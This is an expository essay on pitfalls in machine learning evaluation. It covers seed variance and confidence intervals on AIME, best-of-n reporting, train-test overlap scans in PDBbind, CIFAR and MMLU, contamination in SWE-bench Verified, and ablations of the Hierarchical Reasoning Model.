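An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into changes in a network's weights. Most developers of language models use one called AdamW, although many papers have claimed that a newer optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and Hall (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, attribute many of these claims to unequal tuning and poor evaluation. They tuned the optimizers carefully and compared them at several model sizes. The fastest were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, which saves about 9% of the training rather than the half that a twofold speed-up would save.

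They also found that two optimizers can swap ranks before training ends, because the updates shrink towards the end of a run. A team that stops both runs halfway to save compute may therefore pick the worse optimizer, even after tuning both equally.

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had the same problem earlier. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) reran neural methods published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. Simple methods, such as looking for similar users or items, outperformed 11 of the 12 they could reproduce. None of the neural methods was consistently better than older techniques that also learn from data. Every paper had claimed substantial progress, but beating the baselines in a paper's own table shows little if the table omits the strongest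 ones.

### What a program can do, and what it costs

A program can replace the reward with a random one, and it can truncate questions and count how often the model completes the missing text exactly. It can also compare two configuration files and stop if the prompts or length limits differ, count the tuning runs used for each method, and block further steps until the baseline is within sampling error of a published score.

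Someone still has to decide which published score is comparable, as the two MATH tests show. Setting equal budgets also takes judgement, because 20 runs may be plenty for a method with two settings but far too few for one with eight. The hardest decision is which method is the strongest rival. It may come from an older tradition or have appeared last month, so a person or AI agent that copies baselines from an old paper will miss it.

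Training with random rewards detects gains that don't depend on the reward, whether they come from the algorithm, the prompt format or the model's habits. *Spurious Rewards*, in its 2026 conference version, recommends such runs as a standard control, together with tests on several model families. The control can't show that a test is uncontaminated, since true rewards may also help a model recall answers. Asking a model to complete half-finished questions detects wording it has memorised, but not answers it learned from reworded copies. Rerunning the baseline detects an understated starting score, but not contamination that raises scores both before and after training.

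Rescoring an untrained model or testing it on half-finished questions takes one pass through the test and no training. Random rewards require a full training run for each model and seed, so two model families with three seeds each need six extra runs. Tuning the baseline as much as the new method usually takes the most compute. If a team tried 40 versions of its own method, it should also run 40 versions of the baseline.

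## Repeated seeds and the thirty-question mathematics test

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong school students that researchers also use to test language models. Each year's set has 30 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless. Suppose a model gets 15 right, a score of 50%. On another 30 questions of the same difficulty it might do better or worse. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is

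√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 32% to 68%. A gain of 3.3 points in a single run is just one more right answer.

Repeating a run with only the seed changed is a negative control. The method is the same, so any difference between the scores is noise, and a claimed gain has to be large compared with that noise.

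### The same model, run again

A language model samples its words partly at random, so a new seed produces new answers without retraining. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models 20 times each on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points. In their table of re-evaluated models, the standard deviations for AIME 2024 are mostly 3 to 7 points.

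Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choice is, also shifted scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computer clusters gave AIME 2024 scores up to 8 points apart. Some of that gap may come from answer sampling. If each cluster's score is an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, sampling alone would typically spread the five averages over about 4 points.

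The researchers then re-evaluated models that other teams had built by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The table gives the average and standard deviation of ten runs for some of these models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
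| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS models' reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other tests disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

Their main chart compares the gains with the spread of single runs, which is too strict a test for averages of ten runs. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 has a standard error of √((4.8² + 5.5²)/10), or about 2.3 points, so the model is probably better at those 30 questions. On AIME 2025 its lead is only 1.7 points, with a standard error of 2.6, and this result weakens the claim more than the variation between seeds does.

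Some gains held up. Oat-Zero, a reinforcement learning method, raised the MATH-500 score from 64.3% to 79.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been through DeepSeek's earlier training. Gains from training on larger models' worked solutions also held up. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, while the comparison model scored 12.3% and 7.3%.

### Noise from answers and noise from questions

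*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from the answers a model happens to give, and the other from the questions that happen to be on the test. Repeated runs on the same questions measure only the variance from the answers.

R1-Distill-1.5B scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, which gives a total standard error of 8.3 points by the formula above, or a variance of about 68. The runs had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so answer sampling accounts for about 23 of that variance and the choice of questions for the other 45. Averaging ten runs reduces the variance from answer sampling to 2.3, but the total standard error falls only to 6.9 points. Even unlimited runs couldn't bring it below 6.7. The error from the choice of questions matters only if the score is supposed to reflect mathematical ability in general, as it usually is.

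Treating repeated answers to the same question as independent makes the standard error look much smaller than it is. *RLVE* (2025), a reinforcement learning study, averages 64 answers to each AIME question, or 1,920 answers per contest. At 50% accuracy, counting all 1,920 as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the answers to each question first and then calculating the standard error across questions. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, it removes the variation between answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions.

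### What changes when the model is trained again

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested finished models, so their runs can't show whether a method would produce an equally good model a second time. Retraining brings in more sources of variation:

- the network's starting weights;
- the order in which it sees the training data;
- the split of the data into training and test sets;
- the search for good hyperparameters, meaning settings such as the learning rate that the team chooses before training.

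Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these on five tasks, including image classification and language inference. They varied one source at a time, with 200 training runs for most sources and 20 separate searches for each method of choosing hyperparameters. The data split produced the most variance. Starting weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as data order and, on average, the hyperparameter search.

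Many teams vary only the starting weights. Their runs then share a data split and a set of hyperparameters, and if that split happens to be easy, every score is too high. Write V for the variance of one score and ρ for the correlation between two. The average of k scores has variance

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k.

With ρ = 0.5, three runs reduce the variance to 0.67V and a hundred runs reduce it to 0.505V, about the same as two completely independent repeats. Bouthillier and colleagues found the same limit in practice. On the task where varying only the weights helped most, no number of runs was worth more than about two full repeats.

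A hundred runs that varied everything except the hyperparameter search were as informative as two to 100 full repeats, depending on the task. They took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 runs that each had their own search. The tasks used fairly small networks that did not sample written answers, so the proportions could differ for a language model taking AIME.

### Two methods with three seeds each

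Suppose a team trains an old and a new method three times each. It scores each trained model on AIME, averaging many answers per question:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 44 | 45 | 43 | 7 |
| New method | 46 | 47 | 54 | 49 | 19 |

The new method leads by 6 points. The standard error of that difference is √(7/3 + 19/3), or about 2.9 points. With only three scores per method, the variances are rough estimates, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96 (assuming roughly normal scores and equal true variances). The interval runs from −2.2 to 14.2 points and includes zero, so the result is inconclusive. Using 1.96 by mistake would give an interval from 0.2 to 11.8 points and an apparently significant gain.

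A permutation test doesn't give a significant result either, even though every score for the new method is higher than every score for the old one. With three scores per method, p can't fall below 0.10, as with the six bacterial samples. If the true difference were 6 points and the spread stayed the same, the team would need about seven seeds per method for an 80% chance of a significant result. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommends using this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, to choose the number of runs.

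In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, comparing two methods using one run of each missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and reported an improvement in about 10% of cases where there was none.

### Reporting the best of ten

Reporting the best of several runs inflates a score, as it did for the team with 40 versions of its method. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. R1-Distill-1.5B has a mean score of 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Its best of ten runs would average about 28.7 + 1.54 × 4.8, or 36.1%, which is nearly DeepScaleR's average score, without any further training.

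Teams can have a good reason to report their best run. Companies often train several copies of a model and deploy the best one, so its expected score can be more useful than the mean. But this score depends on how many copies a team trained. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) proposes Boo-n, short for "best out of n", which estimates the expected best score for a fixed n that every team can use.

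To calculate it, a team trains m models, where m is at least n, and ranks them from worst to best on the validation data. The test score of the model in place j gets the weight

(j/m)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/m)ⁿ.

With four models and n = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. If the test scores in validation order are 40, 44, 43 and 47, Boo-2 is 44.75. The mean is 43.5, and a team that published only its chosen model's score would report 47.

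Choosing the best run on validation data also limits the inflation. If the validation and test scores have correlation ρ, the expected excess in the test score is ρ times the figures above. Bajgar and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.10 and 0.18 when they retrained two models with fixed hyperparameters, so choosing the best run on validation data hardly raised the test score. When the hyperparameters varied too, the correlation for one of the models was 0.83, and its expected test accuracy rose from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with five. Boo-n doesn't work for searches in which each trial depends on earlier results. Teams could also choose the n that suits them, unless a field agrees on one.

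### Earlier trouble in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train programs to play games or control simulated robots ran into these problems years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings but different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms (p = 0.0016).

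The p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. It appears to be calculated from scores throughout training, and successive scores within a run aren't independent. There are also 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose their split. Still, the experiment shows that with five seeds per method, equivalent methods can look convincingly different.

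For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs and compared the median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that reliable medians need 50 to 100 runs. They recommend averaging the middle half of the scores instead, which needs fewer runs. They also recommend reporting confidence intervals, though their own were too narrow with three runs.

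Agarwal and colleagues also found a ranking that depended on how the scores were chosen. An algorithm called CURL had apparently beaten an older one called DER, but the CURL paper relied on maximum scores, much as the graph detector results came from the best checkpoint. When they scored DER the same way, it did far better than the published CURL result.

### When nobody can afford a second run

Repeating training with different seeds can require a lot of compute. One training run in *RLVE* took between 350 and 1,500 H100 GPU-hours. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) uses a single training seed because each run took at least 120 hours on specialised hardware. It reports 16 answers per AIME question but states that these do not replace separate training runs.

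Bajgar and colleagues reply that researchers should study models they have the resources to evaluate properly. They mainly criticize teams that have the resources for many runs but use them to find a better-looking score. Their advice suits most academic papers, but it would rule out research on the largest models. Three checks that take fewer resources cover part of the uncertainty.

A team can repeat the experiment on a smaller model. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares a new algorithm with GRPO on models with about 2 and 4 billion weights. Across three data seeds, the larger model's gains on AIME 2024 were 1.2, 5.0 and 7.9 points, an average of 4.7 with a 95% interval from −3.7 to 13.1. The new algorithm was ahead for every seed on all six benchmarks and both models. This is better evidence than AIME 2024 alone, although the 48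 comparisons come from only eight pairs of runs.

Repeating small-scale runs can't show whether the noise or the gain will be the same in a large model. The advantage of new optimizers over AdamW, for instance, shrank as models grew. Two runs at the intended scale are better than one but give only a rough idea of the spread. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two seeds of one method differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except one, where they differed by 4.0.

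The second check compares two models question by question. Both tend to fail on the hard questions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the noise. Suppose model A solves five AIME questions that B misses, and B solves two that A misses. A leads by three questions, or 10 points. The standard error of the paired difference is about 8.6 points, compared with about 13 for two unrelated tests at 50% accuracy, but this is still too large for a 10-point lead to be conclusive.

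Pairing works better on longer tests and when combined with averaging over many answers. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this combination reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. But the comparison is between two particular trained models, so pairing won't reveal whether one of them had a lucky training run.

The third check is a confidence interval over the test questions, which needs only the existing answers. It accounts for variation from the choice of questions but not from retraining, and it can be too narrow when questions are related. Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors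 in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### Errors caught, errors missed and the price of another seed

Repeating a run with different seeds shows when a gain came from a lucky seed, and a complete record of the runs shows when a reported score was only the best of many. Repetition does not detect errors that affect every run alike, such as leakage, a badly tuned baseline or a scoring bug. A method called LIMR raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%. That gain was about six times the standard error from answer sampling, so more seeds would only have confirmed it. On AIME 2025, the score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such differences between the two contests to overfitting to the older one.

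Running the test ten times requires no extra training, but training two methods with three seeds instead of one takes four extra runs, or 1,400 to 6,000 processor-hours at the rates in *RLVE*. A team that has saved the models' answers can calculate paired differences and intervals over questions without extra runs, and *evalci* (2026), a software library, does this automatically. A program can also mark a gain as not significant when its interval includes zero, but it can't correct for runs that the team never logged.

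## Overlap scans in protein-binding and coding benchmarks

When test items leak into training, scores are inflated for every seed, so rerunning with different seeds doesn't reveal the leak. Shuffling labels row by row doesn't reveal it either, because the copies get unrelated labels. An overlap scan checks the data directly by comparing each test item with the training items and listing the pairs that are too similar.

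Drug design is one field where this mattered. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists would like to predict how strongly a candidate molecule, or ligand, will bind before they make it. The largest training resource is PDBbind, a database of 19,443 complexes, each a protein with a ligand attached, and their measured binding strengths. Binding strength is given as pK, a logarithmic scale on which one unit is a tenfold difference. Developers usually train on PDBbind and test on CASF2016, a separate set of 285 complexes.

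### Relatives of the test complexes

Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every CASF complex with every training complex. Their program removes a training complex if it meets three conditions with respect to any test complex:

- The proteins have a TM score above 0.8. This score compares three-dimensional shapes and runs from 0 to 1.
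- T + (1 − d) is above 0.8. T is the chemical similarity of the two ligands, from 0 to 1, and d is the typical distance between their atoms, in ångströms, once the proteins lie on top of each other.
- The pK values differ by no more than 1.

Under the second condition, ligands with a chemical similarity of 0.6 match only if they lie within 0.8 ångströms of each other, while identical ligands can be up to 1.2 ångströms apart. The program also removes any training complex whose ligand is nearly identical to a test ligand (T above 0.9) and whose pK is within 1 of the test complex's, regardless of the protein.

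Comparing shapes finds related proteins that comparing sequences could miss. For example, one test protein and one training protein share only 53% of their sequence but have identical binding pockets.

The scan found nearly 600 close pairs, involving 49% of the test complexes. Graber and colleagues eliminated these pairs by removing 711 training complexes, about 4% of the total. They then removed another 1,451 that closely resembled other training complexes, and called the remaining set PDBbind CleanSplit.

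They retrained several methods on it, including Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018, and GEMS, their own network. The table gives the root-mean-square error on CASF2016 in pK units; lower is better.

| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |
| Average of the five most similar training complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
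| Average of the five with the most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |

After cleaning, Pafnucy's typical error rose from about 11-fold to about 30-fold. This was only slightly better than the pre-cleaning result of the five-complex average, which involves no learning. GenScore, a more recent network, had a much smaller relative drop in performance and ended at 1.362.

The row without the protein shows a partial-input baseline, like the classifiers that were not given the premise. On the original data, even this baseline beat several published networks.

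### What the higher errors measure

CleanSplit has about 12% fewer training complexes than the original, and less data alone could raise the error. Graber and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. By their criteria, 144 of the test complexes never had a relative in PDBbind. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 after training on the original data and 1.367 after training on CleanSplit, so the smaller training set gave the lower error. Removing 2,162 complexes at random and retraining Pafnucy would be a more direct control.

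The third condition creates another problem because it makes the filter use the test answers. Graber and colleagues keep relatives with a very different pK because a small chemical change with a large effect is instructive. Any close relative still in the training set therefore has a pK that is more than one unit off, so a method that copies from relatives loses the helpful ones and copies wrong values from the rest. This probably causes some of the increase in error, and comparing the results with those from a filter that ignores pK would show how much.

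GEMS's lead over GenScore is also weak evidence that GEMS is the better design. GEMS did much worse on CleanSplit at first, and its developers then reworked it substantially but ran GenScore with its default settings. The same kind of unequal tuning made new optimizers look so fast.

The earlier *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) divided PDBBind by protein and ligand similarity and built a new test set from complexes published since 2020. *GRIPHIN*, which presents a later model, reports results on the old test set and on both cleaned versions. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* found major leakage in a related field, even though the usual splits there separate proteins by sequence or metadata.

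### From exact copies to shared phrases

Graber and colleagues could compare all 189 million pairs in their database, but larger collections need a faster method. In lecture slides for a Stanford course, Leskovec (2025) calculates that, at a million comparisons a second, comparing every pair takes about five days for a million documents and more than a year for ten million.

Exact hashing is the fastest method. A program turns each file into a short code, and identical files get identical codes. This method misses almost all other overlap, since changing one comma or one pixel changes the code.

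Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for overlap in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular collections of small pictures with 10,000 test images each. They trained a small network, used its internal representation to find the closest training picture for each test picture, and inspected the pairs by eye. In CIFAR-10, 286 test pictures had a duplicate or very similar picture in the training set, but none was an exact copy, so a search for exact copies would have missed them all. In CIFAR-100 there were 891 matches. Most were the same photograph with a shift, a stretch or different colours.

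For text, the usual method is to look for shared word sequences, or n-grams. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted a test item as contaminated if 13 words in a row also appeared in the training data. This catches a question copied into a longer page but can miss one that has been reworded. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a school mathematics problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, and a reworded version with the same numbers and answer. The two versions share at most four words in a row.

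### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

MinHash tolerates small changes. A program first breaks each document into overlapping pieces, called shingles, of perhaps three words each. The Jaccard similarity s of two documents is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together. The program then does the following:

1. It gives every possible shingle a random number and records the lowest number in each document. Two documents get the same lowest number with probability s.
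2. It repeats this with new random numbers until each document has, say, 100 recorded values.
3. It cuts the 100 values into b bands of r rows, for example 20 bands of 5.
4. It compares two documents only if they agree on every row of at least one band.

Steps 3 and 4 are locality-sensitive hashing. The program sorts documents into buckets by band and never looks at most of the pairs. Two documents agree on a whole band with probability s^r, so they disagree somewhere in every band with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of detecting the pair is therefore

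1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With b = 20 and r = 5, this is about 0.05 at a similarity of 0.3, 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.9996 at 0.8.

A 20-word question has 18 three-word shingles. Replacing one word in the middle changes three of them, so the two versions share 15 of 21 distinct shingles and s is 0.71. The scan detects this pair 98% of the time. Replacing two words that are far apart lowers s to 0.5 and the detection rate to 47%. With three such replacements, the detection rate is 8%.

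Other settings trade false alarms for missed overlaps, or the reverse. Fifty bands of two rows would flag 99% of pairs with a similarity of 0.3, most of them harmless. Ten bands of ten rows would flag few harmless pairs but miss about a third of those with a similarity of 0.8.

The method also fails when a short question sits inside a long page. Even an exact copy of the question in a 1,000-word page has a similarity of only about 0.02. The program has to cut pages into short passages first, or calculate what share of the question's shingles appear in the page.

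### Reworded and translated items

Embeddings can match items that share few words. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the program flags pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. No single threshold works everywhere. When Yang and colleagues tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, a threshold of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions. A threshold of 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions because they all sound alike.

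They therefore used embeddings only to pick the closest training items for each test question, then asked GPT-4 whether any of these was a reworded version of the question. As a positive control, they made 100 pairs, each containing a question and its reworded version, and mixed them with 100 random pairs. The table gives F1 scores for the American history questions. An F1 of 1 means a method caught every reworded pair and flagged no random pairs, and 0 means it caught no reworded pairs.

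| Method | Exact copy | Reworded | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten shared words in a row | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| English embedding | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embedding | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embedding, then GPT-4 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The figure of 0.816 reflects the opposite error, false alarms. If the word scan caught all 100 exact copies, it must also have flagged about 45 of the 100 random pairs. Standard wording can cause this. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, two different algebra questions match because both end with the same four answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on).

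GPT-4's near-perfect scores come from an easy test, because random pairs are much less alike than the closest matches in a real collection. A hundred random pairs are also too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. In FLAN CoT, a training set for language models, the same method found reworded versions of 76 of the 14,042 MMLU questions. If GPT-4 wrongly flagged one harmless pair in 200, it would report about 70 questions even if there were no contamination.

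It is also unclear what should count as contamination. The scan flagged 21 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set written by another language model. One match is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, an exercise that any beginner's course might include. Yang and colleagues also found training and test problems that differ only in names and numbers, but left open whether those count as contamination.

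More recent scans also support looking beyond exact wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which counts similar words as matches, lists 36 benchmark items that only this looser search flagged. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched Olmo 3's open training data using embeddings and a language model as judge. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it found many exact duplicates and a few reworded ones.

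### How much copies raise a score

Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded MMLU test questions, and its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. In a similar experiment, training on reworded HumanEval problems raised CodeLlama's score from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's 67.0%. These are worst cases, because the MMLU models were trained on the reworded test 16 times, whereas a stray copy in ordinary training data is one item among billions.

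On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-110 network misclassified 2.9% of the test images that duplicated training images, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, its error rose to 29.2%. The error would have been about 28.3% if the new images had been as hard as the rest of the test set, so part of the rise came from the new images being harder. The ranking of six networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and only two swapped places on CIFAR-10.

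Copies shared between training and test data sometimes have little effect on scores. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a paper on an image model, removed near-duplicates from its test sets after training and found that the scores barely changed. A scan can show that copies exist, but measuring their effect requires rescoring the test without them or retraining the model.

### SWE-bench Verified

All these methods need the training data, which the developers of most leading language models keep secret. This made overlap hard to check in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and its change has to pass tests it can't see. Each task also has a "gold patch", the repair a human programmer wrote. The bug reports and gold patches are both on the public web.

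OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that led the company to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. An early sign of trouble was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't explicitly ask for, yet the model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version had introduced it. This suggests that the model had seen the task before, but it could also have learned about the parameter from the project's release notes.

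For a broader check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the gold patch and could have given the answer away, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the exact code change from only a task's ID. It is unlikely to have done this without having seen the solution.

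OpenAI gives examples rather than a count. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) ran a similar test and found clear evidence of leakage for more than 65% of the tasks with every model it tried. The models recalled the patch or the tests for more than 18%. The lower figure is safer to rely on because weaker evidence, such as naming the right file, can come from guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the correct file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53% for files outside it.

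The audit also found faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4% had serious flaws. One test calls a function by a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A model that passes has either guessed the name or memorized it, so a higher score on such tasks can indicate contamination. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If models could pass them only by guessing or memorization, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

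OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model produced a complete gold patch. This comparison is a useful control because the procedure didn't find strong contamination in every benchmark. However, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

### Fresh tests and other checks from outside

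Prompting Qwen with half-finished questions, which exposed its memory of MATH-500, is a simpler form of the same probe. Like OpenAI's version, it needs only access to the model. Another approach compares a model's output with the reference solution. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks models to build whole programs from a specification and measures the share of 12-token sequences in their code that also appear in the original. For Claude Fable 5, the share exceeded 50% on 30 of 186 tasks and reached 98% on one. Eight other models did not exceed 50% on any task. Standard phrases can't easily explain the difference, because all the models worked from the same specifications.

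A low overlap is less informative. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little similarity between successful solutions and gold patches, but notes that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model may remember the idea of a repair and implement it with different code. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes asking the same question in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will be the same each time. However, the answer to an easy question with one obvious solution will also be the same each time, even if the model hasn't memorised it.

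Writing new questions after the model's training cutoff avoids most of these problems, and Yang and colleagues call for one-time exams of this kind. But recently created test material can still include older content. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 code repositories created after the reported training cutoffs of three models and found strong signs of memorisation in about 15% of them. One was a collection of Java teaching projects that included material available since 2018. A protein structure published last year can also be closely related to an older one, so a new test set still needs a scan against older public material.

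Benchmark designers can also keep the test questions private, or put a unique marker, called a canary string, in every file so that developers can filter it out of their training data. The filter protects the test only if developers use it and nobody reposts the questions without the marker.

### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers from 22 reviews of particular fields. Princeton University's updated list has 648 papers from 41 reviews. Four of the 41 reviews report duplicates shared between training and test data, and another 11 report related samples in both, such as scans of the same patient.

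The share of papers affected by leakage of any kind varies widely, from 18 of 122 in a review of brain imaging to 21 of 24 in one medical review and 156 of 171 in a review of legal prediction. Averaging these figures wouldn't give a general rate, because the reviews don't come from a random sample of fields and some list only the faulty papers. The legal review supplies almost a quarter of the total number of affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they will have missed some errors.

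### Errors caught, errors missed and the price of a scan

An overlap scan finds copies and close relatives if it measures the right kind of similarity. A word scan misses translations, and a sequence comparison can miss proteins with the same binding pocket. In the EEG study, comparing the photographs would not have revealed the problem, because the test items were related to the training items by when they appeared. A scan also can't detect a feature that gives away the answer, or preprocessing that used the test data. Planting altered copies shows which changes a scan can detect, but not whether real copies have changed in other ways.

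The scan requires no training runs. Having a language model judge one candidate for each MMLU question takes 14,042 calls, and OpenAI's questioning of three models could take up to 22,500 turns, plus the judging. Measuring how the overlap affects the score requires retraining each model at least once. With five folds, GEMS needs five runs of 10 to 60 minutes each on one graphics processor, and Pafnucy takes about 25 times as long. When the training data are secret, outsiders can't retrain the model and can only rescore it on a cleaned or new test.

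## Ablation of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Even when the test data are clean, a paper can credit the wrong part of a system for its score. In 2025, a set of ablations (runs with one part removed or replaced) changed the explanation of a widely publicised result on ARC-AGI, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three input grids with their correct outputs. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

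Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that their network, HRM, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million weights. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. HRM has a high-level module for slow, abstract planning and a low-level module for fast, detailed computation. They based this division on the way different brain areas work at different speeds.

In one pass through HRM, the low-level module updates twice and the high-level module once, and this cycle runs twice before the network gives an answer. An outer loop feeds the network's internal state back in for another pass, up to 16 times. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the weights. The HRM paper credited the brain-like design for the model's performance but included no ablation table, as Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out in *Less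 is More* (2025).

### What carried the score

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran the missing ablations and published them in August 2025 as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first tested HRM on 100 puzzles that it keeps off the internet. HRM scored 32% on these and 41% on the 400 public puzzles. This 9-point drop is weak evidence of overfitting, because its standard error from sampling alone is about 5 points and the two sets may differ in difficulty. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

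The ablations used the public puzzles:

| Change to HRM | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size instead of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Training with one pass instead of two | 13 points lower |
| Training with one pass instead of eight | About half the score |
| Training only on the 400 evaluation puzzles, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Close to the best score |

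The outer loop mattered far more than the two modules, mainly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. So refining an answer step by step at test time, the natural explanation for the loop's benefit, accounted for less than half of it.

The training data were the other large factor. HRM trains on the worked examples, but not the test answers, of the puzzles it will later face. Its input is only the new grid and an ID for the puzzle, so it has to learn during training which rule belongs to which ID. The network still has to apply the rule to a grid it hasn't seen, so ARC Prize overstates the problem when it describes this as memorising solutions to specific tasks. But HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose ID was missing from its training data, which is a serious limit for a system presented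 as a step towards general reasoning.

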